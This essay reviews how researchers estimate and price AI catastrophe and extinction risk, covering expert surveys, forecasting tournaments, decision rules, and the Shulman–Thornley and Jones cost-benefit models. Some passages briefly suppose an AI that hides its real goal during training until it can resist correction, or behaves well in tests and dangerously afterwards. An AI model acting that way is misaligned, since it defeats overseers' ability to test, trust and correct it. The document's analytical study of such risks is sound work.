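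The sample probably overrepresents worried experts. Some nominated themselves, and of the 826 people known to have been invited, only 163 took part. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more concerned than colleagues who ignore it, and each expert rated their own specialty. Some groups of specialists were also small. Only 34 experts claimed to know about environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America.

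The study compares AI risks only with one another, so it can't show whether AI safety deserves money before malaria nets. It doesn't rank the AI risks by benefit per dollar either. The experts estimated that safeguards would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. If the catastrophe did only the minimum $100 billion of damage, that cut would be worth about $10 billion. If it killed a million people, and each life were valued at $240,000, as in the 2023 Copenhagen exercise, the cut would be worth about $24 billion. But nobody has estimated what the safeguards would cost, and the researchers described them so briefly that different experts may have imagined different policies.

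Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) came closer to providing what is needed for a ranking. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, they used a Delphi study with 24 American experts to find out which legal and policy measures would most reduce the probability of catastrophe.

### How far estimates of extinction differ

The most quoted estimates of extinction risk from AI come from AI researchers. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Random groups of respondents saw different wordings of the questions.

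| Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Mentioning loss of control probably made respondents picture a particular scenario. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

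Wording changed other answers even more. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were lower when it included the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but this survey isn't precise enough to support a budget that depends on whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

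Only 15% of the people contacted took part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that AI experts were often highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to core safety concepts. In the larger survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or worried people may choose to study them. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

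A 2022 forecasting tournament tested whether argument would narrow the gap. It had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* About half were specialists in dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how each group debated internally, then joined a group of the other kind, debated again and submitted new forecasts.

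In a forecasting tournament, specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, but they could not reward a correct prediction of extinction because nobody would be alive to receive the prize.

When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the results, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such results, specialists had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%.

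Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Forecasters' short-term accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-term risk, so these results don't show which group to believe about extinction.

The AI results may still be a reason to lean slightly towards the specialists. All four results reflect the same rapid progress, so they count roughly as one piece of evidence. Given that evidence, someone who had trusted both groups equally would raise their trust in the specialists from 50% to about 72%, and their own estimate of the extinction risk from 1.7% to 2.3%. Even these increases are too large, because people can underestimate how quickly AI learns mathematics without underestimating the chance that it kills everyone.

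### AI beside asteroids and volcanoes

A 2022 law required the US government to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. For this assessment, the research organisation RAND (2024) examined six risks: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It considered whether each could cause deaths, destabilise ecosystems, destabilise societies or reduce human capability. Analysts can compare hazards in these terms without first agreeing on a monetary value for each consequence.

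Geologists can use deposits from past eruptions to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt, but there is no such record for AI. RAND's chapter on AI instead describes how AI could contribute to other disasters, including nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the failure of governments or infrastructure. The chapter also covers the risk that people lose power over their own future.

Ranking by hazard is awkward because AI risk overlaps with the other risks it is ranked against. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people, and that AI would help cause three in ten such pandemics. An analyst who enters 1% under pandemics and 0.3% under AI counts 3 million expected deaths twice. Ranking programmes rather than hazards avoids this double counting. A programme that stops people from ordering dangerous DNA gets credit once for each death it averts, whether or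 not AI would have helped the person who ordered it.

### How a scenario becomes a dollar figure

Analysts also need to put a monetary value on the harm, and some researchers have begun to measure AI scenarios in economic terms. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, plotted 12 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, using economic impact as a stand-in for how severe and lasting the harm would be. The mildest scenarios fall below the threshold US agencies use for a national-level event, and the worst is extinction. Stix and colleagues don't estimate how likely any scenario is. They also leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain, so they put no economic value on a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies.

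Measuring extinction on an economic scale can make the loss look small. If an analyst put the loss at $543.5 trillion, each of the 8 billion people alive would be valued at about $68,000. That is roughly 1/200 of the American value of a statistical life and less than a third of the Copenhagen figure. The total is also only four or five years of world output, which treats extinction like a long economic shutdown. A 1% chance of extinction would then be an expected loss of $5.4 trillion, compared with $19 trillion using the Copenhagen figure, and the hypothetical $10 billion AI programme would have a benefit-cost ratio of about 0.5 instead of 1.9.

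Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the problem starts before anyone estimates probabilities, because nobody has a full list of what could go wrong. Analysts can't give a probability to an event nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want one team to write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process as they thought of new dangers.

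They borrow the idea from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One exercise described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta and specified the amount of explosive, the quantity of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. Insurers then had to work out the property damage, lost business and medical claims.

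The simplest version of the mathematics adds up the cost of every catastrophe over a period of t years:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes and each Z is the cost of one. If the costs don't depend on how often catastrophes happen, the expected loss per year is the average number of catastrophes per year times their average cost. The next table applies this to three invented scenarios, using the Copenhagen price for extinction.

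| Scenario | Chance each year | Cost | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on banks | 1 in 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | $10 billion |
| Extinction | 1 in 10,000 | $1.9 quadrillion | $192 billion |

An analyst who counted only past events would estimate all three losses at zero, which is the error Carpenter and colleagues most want to correct. But 94% of the total comes from extinction, the scenario underwriters know least about. They have data on explosions and buildings but nothing comparable on AI systems that escape control.

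Carpenter and colleagues think detailed stories could also calm exaggerated fears, because a vague danger may look less plausible once someone has to spell out the steps. But detail could easily have the opposite effect, since psychologists have found that it can make a story feel more likely even though every extra condition makes it less likely. Keeping the storytellers apart from the underwriters prevents this only if the underwriters aren't swayed by the detail. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process can't remove the deep uncertainty, but it would at least produce guesses that other people can inspect.

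### Choosing without an agreed probability

Economic calculations of what to spend on AI risk, including those by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley and by Charles Jones, need an estimate of that risk. When experts can't agree on one, a budget-holder can use a decision rule designed for deep uncertainty, but the choice of rule can matter as much as which expert's estimate is used.

Suppose a $10 billion programme removes one-thousandth of the risk that AI ends humanity, whatever that risk is. The table covers only the lives of people alive today, valued at $240,000 each, without discounting.

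| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths averted | Benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800 | $0.19 billion | 0.02 |
| 1% | 80,000 | $19 billion | 1.9 |
| 10% | 800,000 | $192 billion | 19 |

If each life is given the same monetary value, the first round of malaria nets has a benefit-cost ratio of 13. The AI programme therefore ranks above the nets if the risk is 10%, and below them at the other two estimates.

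An analyst could average the three estimates in several ways. The mean is 3.7%, which gives a ratio of 7. The median is 1%, which gives 1.9. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the three and taking the cube root, is 0.46%, which gives 0.9, so the programme fails.

The mean is right for someone who thinks each estimate is equally likely to be correct. But 91% of it comes from the highest estimate, so a few experts with high estimates can outweigh many with low ones. High estimates also pull up the mean in real surveys, so in the first question to AI researchers the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast in its tournament was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. This favours the median, but the evidence covers only questions that resolved within about three years. Both averages depend on which experts answered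 the survey, and neither shows how much they disagreed.

Keeping the whole range of probabilities avoids this. The programme's ratio runs from 0.02 to 19. The result would be clear if the whole range were above 1, a pass, or below 1, a fail. Because the range includes 1, the analyst can't say whether the programme passes, or whether it ranks above the nets. That is an honest answer, but a budget-holder still has to decide where to spend the money. A range is more useful for cheap programmes. If the same reduction in risk cost only $100 million, the ratio would run from 1.9 to about 1,900, and everyone could support the programme without agreeing on the probability.

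A government that took the rule of avoiding the worst case literally would reject the programme. Extinction is the worst outcome whether or not the government pays, since 99.9% of the risk remains, and a government that pays also loses $10 billion. Economists often apply the rule to probabilities instead, assuming that the most pessimistic estimate is correct and choosing whatever does best under it. At 10%, the programme has a ratio of 19 and ranks above the nets.

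The objection is that this rule ignores all but the most pessimistic expert. It would give the same answer even if the other 99 out of 100 experts put the risk at 0.01%, and adding one expert who said 50% would raise the ratio to 96. The rule would also favour AI safety unfairly unless analysts were just as pessimistic about pandemics and nuclear war.

A related rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. If the alternative is to do nothing, funding the programme could waste at most $9.8 billion, while refusing could forgo $182 billion, so under this rule the government should fund it. But suppose the government could instead spend the $10 billion on nets, and that they kept their ratio of 13 at that scale. Choosing AI could then forgo about $130 billion in benefits, and choosing nets at most $62 billion, so under the same rule it should choose nets. An analyst using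 this rule would therefore have to know every rival programme before judging this one.

In robust decision making, analysts test a plan under many combinations of assumptions instead of starting with a probability. They find the combinations in which the plan does badly and try to improve it. Researchers at RAND helped to develop the method for problems such as long-term water supply. The next table varies both the risk and the share of it that the $10 billion removes.

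| Share of the risk removed | Ratio if risk is 0.01% | Ratio if risk is 1% | Ratio if risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 19 | 192 |

The programme passes in five of the nine cases, but the analyst chose the cases, so this doesn't mean it has a 56% chance of success. The table is more useful for showing what the decision depends on. If the programme removes one-thousandth of the risk, it breaks even at a risk of about 0.52%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is slightly below that, and the specialists' 3% is well above it. If the programme removes one-hundredth, it passes on both estimates. Research into how effective safety work is might therefore help the decision more than another survey about the chance of extinction.

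The government could also spend $1 billion on testing AI systems first and commit the other $9 billion only if the tests find dangerous behaviour. If the risk is really 0.01% and the tests find nothing, it wastes at most $1 billion.

The main objection to this method is that analysts would still disagree about probability when deciding which cases to include and how many failures to accept. Leaving out the 0.01% column, for example, makes the programme look much more robust. The staged plan also depends on a timely warning. If an AI system behaved well in every test and dangerously afterwards, the warning would come too late for the government to make use of the $9 billion.

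## Shulman and Thornley: a government budget test for preventing catastrophe

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's ordinary cost-benefit rules to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They conclude that the government should spend far more on preventing such disasters, even if future generations don't matter at all. Carl Shulman is an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley is an Oxford philosopher. Their chapter appears in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Longtermism is the view that people today should care a great deal about how the long-term future goes. Most longtermists argue for preventing extinction by pointing to the enormous number of people who could live if humanity survives, but Shulman and Thornley think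 governments can't use that argument and don't need it.

### Posner and Matheny

Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge, made an early attempt to put a monetary value on the end of the world in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He examined asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. He set aside superintelligent machines because he thought it would take decades more science for them to become a real threat. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) agreed that all four dangers deserved more attention, but thought Posner had developed the cost-benefit framework in too little detail and applied it inconsistently.

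In a talk reported by Reason magazine, for example, Posner put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, which was $7 million a life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. Yet he put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a figure that a hostile review in Mises Daily held up as absurd. That is less than $100,000 for each person then alive. An analyst who used both figures in one ranking would value preventing the plague above preventing extinction.

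In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity. He argued that preventing extinction could be worth a lot even if extinction was very unlikely, because the benefit includes all future lives. Shulman and Thornley cite this paper as an example of a method they reject, in which an analyst counts future lives, gets a very low cost per life, and compares it with a threshold that governments set for saving people alive now. If governments funded everything that passed by this method, they would spend more than most citizens would accept.

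An online essay, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, had already estimated the loss from extinction by counting only people alive today. It starts from a population of 7.6 billion with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of about 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in all. Shulman and Thornley make a similar estimate in the form that US agencies use.

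### From $400 billion to 181,500 lives

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so a permanent loss of human control in which nobody died would not count. Their package would cost the following over ten years.

| Part of the package | Cost |
|---|---|
| President Biden's 2023 request for pandemic preparedness, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
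| A network that looks for new pathogens in waterways and sewage | $122.4 billion |
| More staff and money for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round this up to $400 billion. They then calculate the benefit.

1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
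2. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so each person has at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
3. With 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation used in 2021, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
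5. The government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade. Discounted at 7% a year, $1.27 trillion in ten years is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit-cost ratio is about 1.6. The $646 billion includes some benefit to Americans born during the decade, but about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

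Most of these assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley leave out the benefit to people in other countries and the value of preventing disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people. Under assumptions they consider more reasonable, with a life valued at $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is $8.05 trillion and the benefit-cost ratio is just over 20. Both discount rates fit current US rules, since agencies are back to using 3% and 7%.

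The second ratio is about twelve times the first. Most of the increase, a factor of five, comes from assuming a larger cut in the risk, which is the assumption with the least evidence. If the cut stays at 0.1 points, the higher price and lower discount rate raise the ratio only to about 4.

The first ratio also depends on using a price from road safety. American health care researchers often use a threshold of $50,000 per extra year of healthy life, which Shulman and Thornley think has no principled basis and is badly out of date. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, which allows for inflation since the 1990s, the package is worth $412 billion and barely passes. At $50,000, it is worth about half its cost, though they believe many of the individual measures would still pass.

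### The thought experiment behind the 0.1 points

Shulman and Thornley say they don't have room to defend the 0.1-point figure fully. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours in 2025 that differ in whatever we are uncertain about. If the evidence suggests a 55% chance that a Democrat will be the next president, a Democrat wins in 55% of the worlds. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this a low bar.

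This helps a reader picture the claim but adds no evidence for it, because one world in 1,000 only restates a 0.1-point cut. A reader can still check the number against their other assumptions. They combine estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord into a 17% chance of a global catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. In 1,000 worlds, 18 or 19 would have a catastrophe this decade, and the package has to prevent one of them. To justify the 0.5 points, it has to prevent five, which is more than a quarter of the total danger from AI, pandemics and nuclear war. That is a lot to expect of one country's programme, because a pathogen could escape from a laboratory anywhere and other governments also have nuclear weapons.

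The 1.85% may also be too high. Shulman and Thornley assume every full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, though Shulman expects less starvation afterwards than some researchers do. They also treat all of Ord's 10% estimate for AI as a risk of mass death, but it covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, which people might survive. They acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away. If the real risk this decade were a tenth of their figure, the package would have to prevent more than half of that risk.

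The case for the biosecurity measures, which make up 94% of the itemised cost, doesn't depend on any of this. They cost about $30 billion a year. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the measures would just pass if they prevented one in five of them, even if they never prevented anything worse. Nobody can argue for the AI measures this way, because there has been no smaller AI disaster from which to estimate their benefits.

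Since the package is mostly about pandemics, we can learn very little about AI safety from its ratio. The ratio is also an average over the whole package. If half the money brought three-quarters of the benefit, that half would be worth $485 billion. The other half would be worth only $162 billion, less than its $200 billion cost, so the government should drop it.

Shulman and Thornley describe how one safety measure can reduce the benefit of adding another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilization, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but if the government already has one, adding the other removes only 0.25. They use this example to argue that spending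 beyond what cost-benefit analysis supports would bring little extra safety. The example is also a reason to judge each part of their own package with the others in place.

### The AI programme on its own

On the cautious assumptions, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion. A $10 billion AI programme therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.1 × 10/646 = 0.00155 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. Other assumptions change this figure less than one might expect.

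| Assumptions | Cut needed, in points | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million a life, 7% discount rate | 0.0016 | 1 in 65,000 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | 0.0019 | 1 in 52,000 |
| $11.8 million a life, 3% discount rate | 0.0006 | 1 in 161,000 |
| $100,000 a healthy year, 7% discount rate | 0.0024 | 1 in 41,000 |
| $50,000 a healthy year, 7% discount rate | 0.0049 | 1 in 21,000 |

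The invented programme from earlier sections, which cuts the chance of extinction by 0.001 points for $10 billion, would pass with a ratio of about 1.2. It can pass with a smaller cut than the table suggests because extinction kills everyone, not just five people in nine. Valuing the lives of 330 million Americans at $7 million each gives a loss of $2.3 quadrillion. That is more than the $1.9 quadrillion for all 8 billion people at the Copenhagen price, even though it leaves out 96% of the people at risk.

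For the same reason, the test can't rank AI safety against malaria nets, which save almost no Americans, though it can compare the AI programme with road safety or clean air rules.

A cut of 1 in 65,000 sounds easy to achieve. If the AI risk is 10% over a century, as Ord estimates, it is about 1% this decade, and the programme has to remove only about 0.15% of that. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, which covers only extinction, is about 0.05% a decade. The programme would then have to remove about 3% of the risk, which is harder but not absurd.

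No study could detect a change that small in the chance of an event that has never happened. At best, an analyst can break the claim into steps and look for evidence on each. Here is an example with invented numbers.

- There is a 1% chance that AI would otherwise cause a global catastrophe this decade.
- There is a 5% chance that the programme produces a method that would prevent it.
- There is a 50% chance that AI companies use the method.
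- There is a 10% chance that nobody would have found it in time without the programme.

Multiplied together, these give a risk reduction of 1 in 40,000. The benefit is about $16 billion, and the benefit-cost ratio is 1.6. If any one of the four numbers is half as large, the ratio falls to 0.8 and the programme fails the cost-benefit test.

Researchers can get some evidence on the second step by testing whether methods prevent failures in existing systems. Shulman and Thornley describe a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the model kept going right. A method that reliably prevented this kind of mistake, in small and larger models, would make the 5% easier to believe. But Shulman and Thornley also worry that a much more capable system might behave well in training and hide its real goal until it was powerful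 enough to resist correction. Success with today's models is weaker evidence about such a system.

A government could check the third step by inspecting what companies do, or settle it by making the method compulsory. The last step depends on how much others spend, because more spending makes it more likely that somebody would find the method without government help. Shulman and Thornley put world spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. A single private funder, Macroscopic Ventures, plans to give that much in 2026.

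These steps also leave out any harm the programme might do. Some safety research could help companies build more capable systems sooner, and an added risk of 1 in 65,000 would cancel the break-even benefit. Analysts would also need to estimate this added risk, which is no easier to measure than the benefit.

### What voters will pay for the future

Shulman and Thornley say the argument from future generations "overshoots". If losing all future people would be an overwhelming moral loss, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice now. A government that believed this might raise consumption taxes, cut medical care and Social Security, and build underground colonies whose residents would stay isolated, ready to rebuild civilization. Voters would remove such a government from office. Cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, starts from what citizens would pay for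 their own safety, so it rarely justifies charging them much more than that.

Shulman and Thornley do give future generations some weight. They want analysts to add to the benefits whatever people today would pay to protect their descendants, and many would pay something. At $5 a year from each American, this would come to $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build large refuges for survivors. Government analysts have considered moral concerns before. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do.

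It is hard to know how much people would pay, because their views on extinction change with the question. In one survey, 23% judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. The figure rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also had to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. The researchers' summary, the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), concludes that the public's views may be relatively unstable. Longtermists may see this as a chance to persuade people, but it is a problem for a budget office, which needs a figure that stays valid from year to year.

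Critics object that a policy can be unpopular without being wrong. Elected leaders sometimes act ahead of public opinion, as some did in ending slavery, and later generations admire them for it. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, another chapter in the same collection, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue that the standard case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals.

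Critics also doubt that anyone serious wants the extreme policy that Shulman and Thornley describe, since a person can care deeply about future generations and still limit what people today must give up for them. That seems right, and it weakens the claim that longtermism has to demand too much of people today. But a finance ministry needs more than a limited concern for the future to work out how much risk $1 billion of spending has to remove. It can get an answer from cost-benefit analysis, even if that answer rests on uncertain inputs.

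Leaving out future generations also changes how dangers compare. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden describe the usual reasoning. If only the present generation counts, most of the loss comes from the first several billion deaths, but if all generations count equally, the larger loss comes from going from a few survivors to none. Ord estimates a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity's future this century and a 0.1% chance that nuclear war does, which makes AI 100 times as likely to do so. But he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If both kinds of disaster kill billions, AI is only twice as likely as nuclear war to do so, and counting only people alive now removes most of AI's lead.

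Shulman and Thornley nevertheless claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because it would already fund the best measures. For AI, this claim depends on the programme passing the cost-benefit test. If analysts judged that $10 billion of research cut the chance of extinction by only 1 in 200,000, the benefit-cost ratio would be about 0.6. A government that followed the cautious rules would reject the programme, while a longtermist government would fund it, and the two policies could then differ greatly in how much they reduce the risk.

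### Leigh on why governments underspend

Andrew Leigh, the Australian minister and economist, made a similar case in an Australian Treasury lecture at the University of Tasmania in May 2026. He used other work, including that of Charles Jones, rather than Shulman and Thornley's calculation, to argue that standard methods justify large spending on extinction risk even if unborn people count for nothing. He then gave five reasons why governments spend so little.

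Future people can't vote, sue or pay for protection, so their interests count only as far as people today care about them. For someone who gives future lives full weight, this may be the biggest cause of neglect. But it can't explain why a government would fail to protect its own voters, as Shulman and Thornley accuse the US government of doing.

Survival is also a global public good. If one country makes AI safer, every country benefits, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. This incentive explains much of why small countries underspend, but less of why the United States does, if Shulman and Thornley are right that the benefit to Americans alone exceeds the cost.

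Leigh's third reason is that a company keeps much of the profit from building a more capable AI system, while the benefits of safety research spread to its rivals and everyone else. Leigh divides technology into dangerous capability and defensive capacity, and argues that markets reward the first much more than the second. So private spending on safety would be too low even if every company understood the danger.

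The fourth reason is that governments have sparse evidence about extinction and may underestimate the risk. Leigh thinks this uncertainty calls for more prevention when nobody could learn from a failure. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't help a government tell a useful programme from a useless one. Some officials may hold back because they doubt the money would achieve anything, and the break-even sum can't show that they are wrong.

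Finally, prevention brings politicians little credit, because voters can't see a disaster that a government's safeguards prevented. Individual voters also have little reason to study the subject, since one vote changes so little. Leigh points out that rich countries were short of protective equipment and tests when COVID-19 arrived, despite warnings from SARS, Ebola and other outbreaks. Shulman and Thornley see the same difficulty, and hope that longtermists will campaign for prevention even though self-interested voters won't.

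They also suggest that countries share the cost. A $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious assumptions, but a group of countries could find it worthwhile. Australia has about 28 million people, so even if it used the American dollar value for a life, the whole $400 billion package would be worth only about $55 billion to Australians. Leigh recommends that a country of that size specialise in one area, such as biosecurity or testing AI systems, and work with the international network of AI safety institutes.

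## Charles Jones: the share of GDP worth spending on AI risk

Shulman and Thornley tested a package of a fixed size, while Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, asks how big the budget should be. His March 2025 draft, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats human extinction from AI as a one-time danger and calculates what share of GDP Americans should spend to reduce it if they care only about their own lives. Under his main assumptions, the share is 15.8% a year for ten years. When he varies the assumptions, the average is 8.1%.

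These figures seem to rest on a mismatch of units, because the draft measures the value of life in years of income but spending in ten-year blocks. When the units match, the best budget on Jones's main assumptions is zero. Large budgets can still be right only if the risk is higher than he assumes, future people count, or the first dollars do much more good than later ones.

### What Covid suggests

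Jones starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home and closing businesses, to limit a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high, so Jones suggests similar spending could be worthwhile. He and two colleagues had earlier estimated that people would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming it would kill 0.44% of them.

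The comparison supports a smaller budget than the model does. If 4% of a single year's GDP is a reasonable response to a 0.3% risk, the same rate gives about 13% of a year's GDP for a 1% risk. Spread over ten years, that is 1.3% of GDP a year, or about $400 billion, which is a twelfth of the model's 15.8%.

Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Nobody chose it as a budget, either. The economist Judith Chevalier points out in *Existential AI risk* (2025), a comment on the paper, that people who stayed at home were mainly protecting themselves. But someone who pays for AI safety gets almost none of the benefit personally. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York adds in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025) that Covid plainly killed people and the cost of fighting it was well defined, whereas it is less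 clear what investment in AI safety would consist of.

### How the model works

In the model, society has an income y to divide between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or never threatens anyone again. Society chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here u(c) is the welfare people get from consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the welfare of the rest of their lives, and β discounts V. Spending more reduces consumption today but raises the chance of survival.

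Jones assumes that spending lowers the risk with diminishing returns:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk starts at δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α sets how quickly. Under the main assumptions, the risk starts at 1% and can't fall below 0.5%. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the risk that is still removable, so the first year's GDP cuts the risk to 0.75% and the second cuts it to 0.625%.

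| Input | Main value | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life | 180 years of consumption | 90 to 270 years |
| Time until the danger arrives | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |

Jones gets the 180 by dividing $10 million, a standard American value of a statistical life, by average annual consumption of $56,000. A typical 40-year-old will have 30 years left instead of 40 when the danger arrives, so Jones reduces the value by a quarter. Discounting at about 1% a year then lowers it to about 122 years of consumption. He sets risk aversion (η) at 2.

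Society should keep spending until another dollar of safety costs as much welfare today as it adds to the expected future. Jones rearranges this condition into a formula:

s / (1 − s) = E × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, E is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of remaining life as a multiple of consumption. For a rough minimum, Jones multiplies an E of 0.01 by a 1% risk and a v of 180, and gets 1.8% of GDP.

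### What Jones found

Solving the full model gives much larger budgets than the rough calculation. The table shows how the results change when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Change from the main assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk starts at 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
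| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

If spending is more effective, the best budget falls from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP, because it takes less money to achieve most of the possible reduction in risk. So a larger best budget doesn't always mean the money does more good.

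Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33% of them, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. With modest concern for future people, the average rose to 18.4%. When the starting risk could be as high as 10% instead of 2%, the average was 20.7%.

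### Years and decades

The model counts income over the whole period, which is ten years on the main assumptions, so spending 15.8% of it costs 1.58 years of income. The value of a life should also be measured in ten-year periods, which would make it 12.2. Jones enters 122, the figure in years, so lives get ten times too much weight relative to money.

By Jones's own figures, the budget he recommends costs more than it is worth. He calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, but the budget costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. Each person would give up about $88,000 of consumption over the decade to cut their chance of dying by 0.33 percentage points, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

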